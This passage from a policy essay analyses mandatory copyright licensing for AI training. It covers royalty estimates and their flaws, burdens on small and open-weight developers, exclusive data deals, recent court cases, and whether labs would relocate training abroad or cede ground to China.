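Peukert recommends a "modest" royalty, but the results imply a royalty of about 51% of sales. AI firms keep $2.3 billion of their sales, creators get $2.2 billion, and administration costs $0.24 billion.

The rate is high because the model starts from a very small industry. Peukert estimates American AI revenue before any royalty at about $2.25 billion, based on OpenAI's worldwide revenue of $12 billion. Peukert also cites an estimate of $7 billion for the industry, and the same royalty would be about a third of that.

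AI companies now sell far more. Paying creators and administering the payments would cost $2.4 billion, which is less than 4% of Anthropic's worldwide sales at its recent rate of $67 billion a year. Peukert's figure covers only the United States, so royalties in other countries would add to the cost, but other AI companies would share it. If Anthropic took all $2.4 billion from its spending on research compute, the earlier formula gives a delay of about four weeks.

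The $2.2 billion is not a reliable estimate of what new works would cost, though. It seems to come from a calculation like this one, using figures in Peukert's appendix:

404 × 0.015 × 0.214 × $1.64 ≈ 2.1.

The last three numbers are the ageing rate, the fall in new works and the cost of making one work, which Peukert bases on a 2011 estimate for songs. The 404 is the highest price in dollars that users would pay for AI, but it should be the number of existing works. In the model, the result counts as billions of dollars. The ageing rate is monthly, while the welfare figures are yearly. Funding the missing works for all twelve months would cost about $26 billion.

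Peukert warns that the numbers are stylised illustrations and not policy advice. They are best read as showing how the argument works.

### Why the ranking does not measure pace

The model ranks rules by their effect on welfare, not on the pace of AI. Peukert takes algorithmic progress as given, and the model's AI firms buy no chips and do no research. They also pass nearly the whole royalty on to users. A 51% royalty roughly doubles the price of AI, but users buy almost as much as before, so the firms keep about the same revenue after paying it. A real lab that could not raise its prices that much would have to find the money elsewhere, possibly from its research budget. Peukert thinks the ranking would change only if royalties severely harmed innovation.

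Welfare and pace differ most under the licensing market. It ranks second on welfare, but its figures imply that owners and administrators take about 97% of AI sales, and the remaining 3% would not pay for frontier research.

The statutory licence's advantage over the free exception depends on m, which Peukert chose by judgement rather than measurement. Welfare in the model grows with the square of A, so with m at 0.5, a 21% fall in new works removes about 21% of welfare. Subtracting the cost of the licence from that loss leaves the $19 billion gap between the two rules. They would be about equal if m were 0.05, a tenth of Peukert's value, so the ranking is fairly robust to this assumption, but the size of the benefit is not.

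The value of γ is harder to defend for language models. With γ at 2.88, losing 8% of the works reduces A by 21%. Yet Fan and colleagues removed 8% of the tokens from a web dataset and found almost no change in scores on general knowledge. Test scores don't measure users' willingness to pay, and a larger model might have lost more, but the gap between 21% and roughly zero is very wide. Peukert estimated γ from a dataset of images, and the images that owners withdraw may be more distinctive than blocked web pages.

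The best rule is different in other economists' models. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that owners and developers cannot negotiate because there are too many works. The best rule then depends on how much AI harms the original creators and how much it needs their works. Gans finds that deciding afterwards whether a use was allowed, as courts do under fair use, can produce more welfare than either full copyright or none.

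### Whether frontier models need fresh works

Some uses of AI need new data constantly. Peukert cites a news site whose personalised recommendations lost half their value in 17 hours without fresh data on what readers clicked. Training data for general language models loses value much more slowly. Peukert puts its half-life at three to five years, on the grounds that models trained on text up to 2019 were still useful for general tasks in 2025.

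A chatbot can also answer questions about today's news by looking up articles. Its developer needs access to the articles but doesn't have to train on them, so a shortage of journalism would make those answers worse long before it weakened the model's ability to reason.

Coding models kept improving quickly even though people nearly stopped posting new answers on Stack Overflow, the best-known source of human answers to programming questions, because the labs had other material to train on. This suggests that capability doesn't always depend on fresh public writing, though medicine has fewer substitutes for it than programming does.

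A rough calculation shows how much new writing could matter for pace. Suppose that the output of all writers fell by 21% and stayed there, until the stock of useful text was 21% smaller than it would have been. If that hurt a lab as much as losing 21% of its compute, the delay at fourfold growth would be

D = ln(1/0.79) / ln 4 ≈ 0.17 years,

or about nine weeks. That is longer than the four weeks Anthropic would lose by paying the $2.4 billion, so payment could come out ahead in the end.

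But the calculation favours payment by assuming that writers respond as strongly as Unsplash's photographers, that the royalty brings back all of the lost work, and that missing text does as much harm as missing compute. Fan and colleagues' results make the last assumption doubtful. The timing also weakens the case for payment, because labs would pay from the first year while the shortage would take many years to build up.

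### Whether the money reaches the people who write

In Peukert's model, royalties pay only for works that creators would not otherwise have made. No collecting society could tell which works those are. If it paid the same amount for every new work, total royalties would rise from $2.2 billion to about $10 billion. If it also paid for old works, as India's plan would, most of the money could go to people who had finished writing years ago.

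Publishers would also take a share. Peukert cites research suggesting that publishers receive much of the income from copyright and that royalties are small for all but the top stars. A newspaper can use its share to hire a reporter, but a publisher with a large back catalogue could just as easily keep the money and commission nothing new.

Stack Overflow has sold its users' work without reversing its decline. In 2024 the company agreed to supply its archive to Google and OpenAI. The users who wrote the answers got no share of the money, and some deleted their answers in protest.

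Money matters more to people who write for a living than to scientists. Peukert cites evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect it to pay better. Scientists publish mainly to advance their careers and would probably keep doing so without royalties. Paying them through their publishers would not produce many more drug trials.

A lab that needs new material can also commission it, as labs already do when they pay specialists to write problems and solutions. The lab then gets exactly the work it asked for, and its rivals can't use that work. A royalty is a much less precise way to buy data, because most of the money would pay for works that the lab didn't need or that people would have written anyway.

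The best reason to compel payment is that labs have too little incentive to support public writing voluntarily. If one lab paid for a thousand new investigations by local newspapers, every other lab could train on them for free, so each would prefer to let a rival pay. A royalty on all labs would keep them from leaving the payment to rivals. This is a good argument for funding reporting that would otherwise stop, but a much weaker one for funding material that people produce without pay or that labs can buy directly.

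## Whether only the richest labs could afford it

Most of the delays estimated so far are for Anthropic, which has one of the largest budgets in the industry. Licensing fees that delay Anthropic by a few days could put a smaller developer out of business. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument to the U.S. Copyright Office, warning that a licensing requirement would favour the companies with "the deepest pockets".

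### Fixed bills and royalties

Suppose one lab spends $50 billion a year and earns $40 billion, while another spends $1 billion and earns $200 million. The table compares a data bill of $500 million for each lab with a royalty of 2% of revenue.

| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $40 billion | $200 million |
| $500 million bill as a share of budget | 1% | 50% |
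| 2% royalty | $800 million | $4 million |
| Royalty as a share of budget | 1.6% | 0.4% |

If each lab cuts its compute by the same share, and compute grows fourfold a year, the fixed bill delays the large lab by less than three days and the small one by six months. The royalty delays the large lab by about four days and the small one by only about one, because the small lab spends far more than it earns, as young companies often do. But it still has to pay the royalty while it is losing money, and the Takshashila researchers point out in the Deccan Herald that many developers have no clear path to profit.

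A publisher that has already licensed its archive to the large lab gains from licensing it to the small one at almost any price, so a sensible seller wouldn't charge both labs $500 million. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained told the U.S. Copyright Office that rights owners could take a share of revenue with no upfront payment, and that small companies were already licensing data this way. ASCAP, the music society, said its licences suit both the largest streaming services and neighbourhood shops.

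Clearance costs are harder to scale down, because a letter to a publisher costs the same whoever sends it. A clearance department costing $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the large lab's budget, 2% of the small lab's, and 40% of the budget of a start-up with $50 million. The GDPR, Europe's 2018 privacy law, is a useful precedent because it made companies ask users for consent to some uses of their data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, cites evidence that firms' privacy budgets rose by 29% on average and that the largest firms gained market share. Google and Meta got users' consent more easily than smaller companies did.

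The concern that only the richest labs could afford licences is a good argument against consent licensing but a much weaker one against a statutory licence, under which a developer deals with one body. Peukert recommends a statutory licence partly for this reason, in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition. Every developer would get the same access for a regulated fee, and larger firms would pay more of the total.

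### Whether deals shut rivals out

An exclusive contract can keep a small developer out even if it has the money. In the same 2025 ProMarket series, García, a law professor, argues that leading labs are buying exclusive access to the best archives and building "data moats". Peukert adds that volume discounts or early access can have a similar effect without formal exclusivity.

The known contracts mostly don't match García's description of exclusive deals. She names Reddit as one of OpenAI's exclusive partners, but Sag notes that Reddit also made a deal with Google. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, an online list, shows Shutterstock selling to both Apple and Amazon. *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, from Media and the Machine, a newsletter that follows the market, says non-exclusive terms are the norm. Its examples include Reddit, the Associated Press and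 Axel Springer, whose deals García had also cited.

A deal can still be exclusive in practice if the owner has signed only one. Amazon's 2025 contract with the New York Times lets Amazon train models on the newspaper's articles. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that the contract was the newspaper's first with any AI company. But one newspaper is a small part of a training set. Sag calculates that the Times would need about 316,000 years to produce as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.

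The buyers are mostly large companies. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a trade site's list of more than 40 agreements, names OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as the main ones. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from the newsletter Media and the Machine, counted 91 public deals by June. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. Anthropic had announced none, though its summary of training content lists licensed datasets. A lab can evidently reach the frontier without announcing many deals. The count excludes private contracts, which a former Meta negotiator quoted in the newsletter thinks outnumber public ones by at least 50 to 1.

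Small developers may find it easier to license training data through marketplaces. An industry insider quoted in Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* says OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. More than a dozen companies now act as intermediaries, and some charge by use, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). A start-up could buy a few thousand articles this way without negotiating for a whole archive. Brookings worries that large technology firms will control these marketplaces through their size and technical standards, and that competition authorities would find this control harder to challenge than an exclusive contract.

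A licensing rule would also help companies that own platforms. Meta can train on public Facebook and Instagram posts because its users have accepted terms that allow it. According to the Mercatus paper, anyone else can scrape those posts. Consent licensing would take that option away from Meta's rivals. Sag notes that many of the companies that could license large collections already belong to the biggest technology firms.

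García's remedy is a compulsory licence that would open an archive to every developer after about six months of exclusive dealing. The rate would be deliberately set to be slightly unattractive, so that owners and developers would prefer to negotiate. Since only exclusive deals would trigger the licence, it would seldom apply to the contracts described above. As she describes it, it might also fail to cover a platform that trains on its own users' posts and licenses them to nobody.

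### Whether data keeps anyone out

The Mercatus paper argues that data is an ordinary cost of doing business, which a promising newcomer can cover by raising capital. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, but by November 2024, 16 labs had made models that beat it. The paper also predicts that synthetic data and more specialised models will reduce how much original text developers need.

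Those 16 labs are good evidence that data did not keep competitors out while it was free. But most of them could scrape the web without paying, so we can infer little from them about what would happen under mandatory licensing. The paper says that a majority of popular models trained entirely on public web data. It also argues that regulation usually imposes fixed costs that burden small firms most, which would apply to consent licensing as well.

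Small firms already can't afford the compute needed to compete at the frontier, which is a better reply to Andreessen Horowitz. The Copyright Office similarly notes that licences may not be a small developer's largest cost. Even with free data, a start-up with $50 million couldn't match a lab that spends $40 billion a year on compute. Licensing would matter more to companies that make smaller or specialised models, and to the few that are growing fast enough to catch the leaders.

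### Whether owners would pursue small developers

The large labs may even benefit from paying. Law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that a lab might buy licences it doesn't legally need because each deal is evidence of a licensing market, which weakens later developers' fair use defence as well as its own. Newcomers would then have to pay for training data from the start, whereas the large labs trained their early models without paying for it. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this anticompetitive acquiescence and compare it to music streaming, where the established services paid a disputed royalty for almost a decade before Congress made it compulsory. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases.

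Voluntary licensing deals could plausibly burden newcomers as a side effect, but it is doubtful that large labs sign them for that purpose, and Lemley and Noti-Victor admit that intent is hard to show. OpenAI and Google have both lobbied against mandatory licensing, even though it would burden newcomers far more reliably than a few voluntary deals.

Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that small developers would mostly escape because copyright owners rarely sue companies that can't pay. Suing a four-person start-up costs about as much as suing a giant, and winning may only bankrupt the start-up. Nearly all the major suits are against rich companies. Patent cases follow a similar pattern. Jing cites research in which a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash roughly doubled its odds of being sued by firms that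 own patents but make no products.

Small companies are not always safe from lawsuits. ROSS was small when a suit by Thomson Reuters led it to close, but the two were competitors, so Thomson Reuters had more to gain than damages. Investors may also worry about a suit that nobody has filed yet. Jing expects them to understand that small companies are safe, but they invest in the hope that the company will grow, and if it does, it will be worth suing.

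Jing also warns that collecting societies could make standard claims against many small firms at little cost. A statutory licence run by such a society would therefore probably reach more small developers than consent licensing would, though each would owe less.

### Open-weight and academic developers

Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. Meta could fund its Llama models from advertising, but many universities and non-profits have no such income. A royalty on revenue would cost them nothing if it applied only to their own sales. If it also applied to companies that sell services built on their models, those companies would have to pay for training data they had never seen.

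Consent licensing would be much harder for open-weight developers. Some licences are temporary, such as HarperCollins' three-year deal with Microsoft. When one expires, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can retire the model, but an open-weight developer can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. It also can't stop those people from removing a filter that blocks long quotations from books. Copyright owners would therefore have good reason to charge open-weight developers more, or to refuse.

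These developers could train only on permitted text, as the makers of Comma did, but their models would probably trail further behind. That would also affect start-ups, many of which adapt an open-weight model because they can't afford to pretrain their own. The Mercatus paper lists these free models as one reason entering the market is cheap.

Academics rarely train models near frontier scale, so a licensing requirement that stopped them from training models would not directly delay the leading labs. But it could slow research that the labs use, such as experiments on which kinds of text improve a model.

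### Exemptions for research and small firms

Many legislatures already treat research differently. EU law lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners can't opt out. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the model can't reproduce the works.

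A research exemption can also help commercial developers. In 2024 a court in Hamburg applied Germany's version of the EU exception to LAION, a non-profit that had copied a photographer's picture while building an image dataset. Stability AI used LAION's data to train Stable Diffusion. LAION distributes links rather than pictures, so a company that uses its dataset has to make its own copies. Legislators could require a licence for those copies. Otherwise, a rich lab could have a cooperative non-profit do the copying.

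India's plan postpones payment partly to help commercial start-ups, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, proposes an upfront payment as well as royalties in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, so that creators don't bear the risk of a developer's failure. An upfront payment is fairer to a novelist whose books train a model that never sells, but it brings back the fixed bill that start-ups fear. The group would also limit the compulsory licence to areas such as education, healthcare and non-commercial research, and require consent elsewhere.

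An exemption for developers with low revenue, which India's committee rejected, would cost owners little. At a 2% royalty, excusing a company with revenue below $100 million would cost them at most $2 million a year. To avoid a sudden charge when a company crosses that threshold, the law could apply the royalty only to revenue above $100 million. It would also have to count a parent company's revenue, or a large lab could avoid the royalty by training its models through a small subsidiary.

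### Fewer competitors and the pace of AI

It is unclear how losing small rivals would affect the leading labs. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a company without rivals has less reason to innovate. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $12 billion from a better one. If it has no competitors, the better model adds only $2 billion a year. A newcomer that took the whole market with the better model would gain $12 billion a year.

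There is some evidence of this pressure in AI. The Mercatus paper reports that Google and Microsoft added generative AI to their search engines in 2023 in response to ChatGPT. Google had more data and money than OpenAI, but the smaller company's product apparently made it move faster.

Concentration could also speed up the leaders by giving them more staff, customers and chips. If they could buy 10% more chips because smaller rivals had left, they would reach their milestones about 25 days sooner under the earlier formula. Daryl Lim, a law professor quoted in PYMNTS's *Generative AI Forces Copyright and Antitrust to Collide*, says scale often improves AI's performance. Barnett (2026), in a law journal article, also sees benefits in scale, and adds that developers usually work with several large platforms rather than just one, so a smaller lab may be able to share those benefits while remaining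 a competitor.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied British companies' patents and found the most innovation at moderate levels of competition. In 2011 Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated that Intel's chips would have improved 4.2% faster if its rival AMD had not existed, although buyers would have paid more. But even without AMD, Intel would have had to make better chips to persuade people to replace their old ones. AI companies charge for much of their service by subscription or usage, so they have less need to compete with their own past products.

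Nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI. A data bill of $500 million would not force out any of the richest labs, so they would keep competing, and the short-term effect on the frontier would probably be small. The greater danger is that a fixed bill would stop a future challenger while it was still small. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so a $500 million data bill that year would have exceeded everything it spent on compute.

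## Whether development would move to other countries

A lab that dislikes one country's licensing rule may be able to train its models elsewhere and still sell them in that country. This depends on whether the rule applies to the copying of training data, the finished model, its answers or its sales.

### Where the copying happens

Copyright is territorial. The Berne Convention obliges its members to protect one another's authors, but each country's law generally governs only what people do within its borders. A German novelist therefore has a German copyright, a Japanese copyright and many others, and they don't all give her the same rights. If an American lab copies her novel onto a server in Singapore and trains a model there, Singapore's law determines whether the lab needed permission. German law applies if the lab's chatbot later shows a reader in Berlin long passages from the book.

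A lab may store crawled pages in one country, clean them in another, and train on them in a third, and it needs a legal basis for each copy. It can avoid most of that trouble by doing all the copying in one permissive country. Its researchers don't have to move, because they can control rented computers from anywhere.

| Place | Can a company copy works for training without permission? | Can owners refuse? |
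|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, since 2019, unless the copying unreasonably harms the owner | Generally not |
| Singapore | Yes, since 2021, if it has lawful access | No, and contract terms can't override the exception |
| EU | Yes, if it has lawful access | Yes, by opting out |
| Britain | No, because the exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes |
| United States | Only if the training is fair use, which courts are still deciding | Only where the training is not fair use |
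| China | No exception mentions AI training | In principle, yes |

China's rules look stricter on paper than Japan's. Regulations in force since August 2023 forbid providers of public generative AI services from infringing intellectual property rights when training models. American developers' complaint that Chinese rivals can use whatever they like is mostly about weak enforcement.

International law also limits how permissive a country's copyright exceptions can be. Under a treaty rule called the three-step test, an exception must cover a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the owner. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that the EU's text and data mining exception passes this test when developers use it for training. A country that let companies train on pirated books might have more trouble defending its exception.

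### Whether an imported model is a copy

Britain is the clearest example of how training abroad can make a strict national rule ineffective. Getty Images, which sells photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability is a London company, but during the 2025 trial Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

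Getty then relied on a British rule that an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that software such as an AI model can be an "article", but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty took that point to the Court of Appeal in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty loses, developers can avoid Britain's ban on unlicensed commercial training by training abroad, but if it wins, many foreign models that people download in Britain could need licences.

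A court in Munich reached nearly the opposite conclusion a week after the London ruling. GEMA, the German music society, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when given simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception didn't cover them. The ruling was open to appeal.

Even the Munich approach would require far less than mandatory licensing. It applies to works that a model has memorised, and models memorise only a small part of their training data. A developer could reduce memorisation by removing duplicate copies of songs from the training data, and license the few works that its model still reproduces.

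A strict rule about imported models would burden open-weight developers most. Someone who downloads an open-weight model in Munich puts the whole model, including any copies of training data inside it, on a computer in Germany, whereas a company that keeps its model on American servers sends Germans only the answers. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, from a group of legal scholars, warns that a rash decision by the EU's highest court could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, without solving the question of creators' consent.

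### The first AI case at the EU's highest court

The case Like Company v. Google prompted this warning. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one about Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the site reported a singer's wish to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article, it added a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention. Like Company claims that Google trained on its articles and copied them in Gemini's answers.

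In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. But he added that EU law generally permits training under the mining exception, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun deliberating.

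The exception has two conditions that could still keep developers from using a lot of data. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar would bar developers from using obvious pirate sites or breaking technical protection, and would require them to respect opt-outs. Szpunar thinks even a sentence in a website's terms of service could count as an opt-out, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Such terms restrict crawling on far more of the web than robots.txt does, so the EU's fairly mild rule could become much stricter as crawlers get better at processing legal text, without any change in the law.

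Szpunar's opinion also has a section on whether EU copyright can protect works against training outside the Union. It is part of his discussion of the training questions, where he says some of his views are provisional. If the judges take his advice and decline to answer those questions, they will probably leave this one open.

EU law can regulate an AI model's answers more easily than its training. Gemini fetches articles from the web when a user asks about the news, and Szpunar thinks EU law can regulate this without breaking the principle of territoriality. Google could infringe copyright if Gemini got around a paywall, or if its answer followed an article's wording so closely that readers no longer needed the original. Anyone may repeat facts, and Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably didn't infringe.

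A developer can't avoid a rule about answers shown in Hungary by moving its data centre to Singapore. ICLE wants Britain to apply copyright to outputs in a similar way, allowing broad use of works in training and strengthening creators' claims against outputs that closely resemble them. That would remove much of the reason to train abroad. However, an author whose book improved a model would be paid nothing if the model's outputs never resembled the book, so the proposal isn't a form of mandatory licensing.

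### Rules that apply where the model is sold

The EU's AI Act is meant to stop developers from avoiding the opt-out rule by training elsewhere. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe from weaker rules abroad. Judges can use a preamble to interpret a law, but it doesn't create duties by itself, and no court has settled how far the duty applies to training outside the EU.

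Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. Most leading Western labs signed a voluntary code with a chapter on copyright, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A sensible lab would probably comply with the current rule, because the experiments on small models suggest that respecting opt-outs reduces general capability only slightly. Checking whether it has complied is harder. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar refers owners to the public summaries of training content that the Act requires. But those summaries don't name the specific websites a lab crawled, so a blogger who opted out can't use them to tell whether the lab ignored her choice.

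If the EU attached consent licensing to sales in the same way, complying would be much more expensive. A lab could train all its models on licensed text, train a second, weaker model for Europe, or keep its best model out of Europe. Meta did something like the last of these in 2024, when it withheld its new image-reading Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute there was over privacy. If labs chose either of the last two options, Europeans would get worse AI, and the frontier elsewhere would advance almost as before.

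Developers can avoid a royalty only by giving up the sales on which they owe it. Suppose a country provides a share s of a lab's worldwide revenue G, and the lab keeps a fraction m of each dollar it earns there after the cost of serving customers. If it leaves, it loses

m × s × G.

A royalty at rate r on local sales costs a lab r × s × G, where G is its worldwide revenue and s is the country's share of that revenue. The lab should stay as long as r is below m, its profit margin on local sales before the royalty. A royalty on worldwide revenue costs r × G, so the lab should stay only if r is below m × s. With m at 50%, a country that provides 2% of the lab's revenue could charge up to 1% of worldwide revenue before the lab did better by leaving, while a market that provides 25% could charge up to 12.5%. The worldwide charge in India's plan is therefore much riskier for a country with few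 paying customers than for the United States or the EU.

Some developers could still avoid either kind of royalty. A lab might bill local customers through a foreign subsidiary, so the law would have to count sales by where the users are. The country could collect the royalty from the lab's local offices or business customers, but a foreign developer of an open-weight model may have neither.

Trade pressure could lead a country to drop even a legally sound royalty. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A royalty on American AI companies could easily provoke the same reaction.

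Individual EU member states have less freedom than the Union to set licensing rules. Belgium gave authors and performers a right to payment from streaming services and video platforms, and they cannot sign that right away. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises an opinion of 19 November on that law. Szpunar accepted such payments in principle, but thought that some of Belgium's detailed rules breached the freedom to provide services across the EU. He also thought that press publishers must be able to refuse a use of their articles or allow it for free. The case isn't about AI, but similar reasoning would make it hard for one member state to impose a statutory licence that owners cannot refuse.

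### Whether labs have moved

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, predicts that strict limits on data mining "will trigger the relocation of firms to more permissive jurisdictions". It also estimates that, compared with consent licensing, the opt-out rule would add €942 billion to the EU's GDP by 2035 and an exception without opt-outs would add €1.2 trillion. By that estimate, opt-outs would reduce the possible gain by about a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which removing the opted-out websites barely changed a model's scores. Europeans can also benefit from models trained elsewhere, so a loss of European training needn't mean an equal loss of productivity.

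Savona (2024) describes a similar "data-haven hypothesis" that strict privacy, intellectual property or tax rules push cloud services and data hubs towards countries with weaker ones. This plausibly explains where data centres are, but countries with weak rules in one of these areas often have weak rules in the others, as well as cheap land and electricity, so it is hard to tell which of these attracts data centres.

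Statistical comparisons of countries offer some support. Peukert reports that research output, patents and new ventures grow about 0.5% faster in countries whose copyright law allows data mining or has similar exceptions. If that means half a percentage point a year, such a country would be about 5% ahead after ten years. But the studies can adjust only for broad differences such as population, prosperity, the rule of law and spending on research. A government that wants a technology industry may pass a copyright exception and also pay for universities and computers, and the figures would then look much the same even if the exception did nothing. Patents and new ventures are also a poor measure of frontier AI development, where a handful of labs matter.

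Copyright seems to have been a minor factor in where the leading labs are based. Japan has had a broad copyright exception since 2019 and Singapore since 2021, yet the leading labs are in the United States, where the law is unsettled. They have stayed there because the country has the capital, engineers and computers. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15%.

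Restrictions on chip sales have moved some training to other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 4.8 petabytes of data on 60 hard drives in their luggage, to train models on American chips that China couldn't buy. A company facing a licensing mandate could take a dataset of books to Singapore just as easily.

No leading lab has yet faced a binding licensing rule in the country where most of its computers are. Legal uncertainty hasn't been enough to drive the labs out, but they might move if American courts or Congress barred them from using most of the web.

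Moving would be slow at frontier scale because the largest data centres take years to build. If an American lab had only a quarter of its computing power abroad and did all its research there, it would be a year behind, assuming computing power grows fourfold a year. That is longer than most of the delays from licensing estimated so far. The lab might do better to send only pretraining abroad and do the rest at home. But American law, like Britain's, restricts imports of copies that would have been illegal to make at home, so copyright owners could argue that the lab had no right to bring the model back.

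### The argument about China

OpenAI's warning that America would lose the race to China assumes that Chinese developers will use copyrighted works whatever American law requires. Some evidence supports this assumption. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained an image-reading model partly on books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. The library's operators wrote in early 2025 that they had given fast access to about 30 companies, most of them Chinese. American labs have used pirate libraries too, but a strict American rule could give Chinese labs an advantage they don't have now.

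Under mandatory licensing, American labs would have to pay for text that Chinese labs might get free, whereas both have to pay for electricity. This difference weakens the reply that the argument from foreign competition would also excuse American labs from paying for electricity, or for anything else that raises their costs.

A better reply is that a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back more than a lack of data. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on exporting advanced chips to China. If Chinese labs already have the same text as American labs and are still behind, requiring American labs to pay authors more would not ease that shortage.

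The outcome depends mostly on the size of the American lead. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A 5% royalty that came entirely out of Anthropic's research computing would delay the company by about 40 days, so American labs would keep most of that lead. Consent licensing threatens the lead more, because the experiments with openly licensed text suggested a delay of roughly four to six months, and possibly much longer if the labs ran out of text. China could then catch up or move ahead, as OpenAI warned.

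A rule about sales would cover Chinese models sold in America too. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese company MiniMax in Los Angeles in September 2025 over its video generator. An American judgment may be hard to collect in China, however. No American rule would stop Chinese companies, or China's government, from using unlicensed models at home.

### Three cases for the world's pace

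Mandatory licensing in one small country would hardly slow frontier AI. Suppose the country provides 2% of Anthropic's revenue and charges 5% of local sales. Anthropic would owe about $67 million a year, and cutting its spending on research computing by that amount would delay the company by less than a day. It could also raise its prices in that country. Consent licensing in a small country would mainly stop people from training models there, and few frontier models come from small countries.

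If the United States acts alone, the delay could be much larger, because most of the leading labs would have to comply. Chinese labs would limit the delay worldwide. If they reached each capability seven months after American labs would have reached it without licensing, the worldwide delay would be at most seven months. It could be longer, though, because Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs and published methods, and slower American labs would give them less to learn from.

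If most large markets, including China, required licensing together, there would be no strong rival elsewhere to overtake the leading labs, so frontier AI would be delayed worldwide by about as long as those labs were. The total cost of a royalty would depend largely on how the countries calculated it. If each took 5% of local sales, a lab would pay 5% of its revenue in total, but if each charged a share of worldwide revenue, the charges would add up.

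Such an agreement is the least likely of the three cases, because any country that stayed out could attract data centres and researchers. Japan and Singapore would have to reverse rules they adopted partly to encourage AI development. Charging royalties where models are sold would make staying out less attractive, since a lab that trained in Singapore would still owe royalties on its sales in America and Europe. Consent licensing would need much closer cooperation between countries, including a way to check what a lab in another country had copied.
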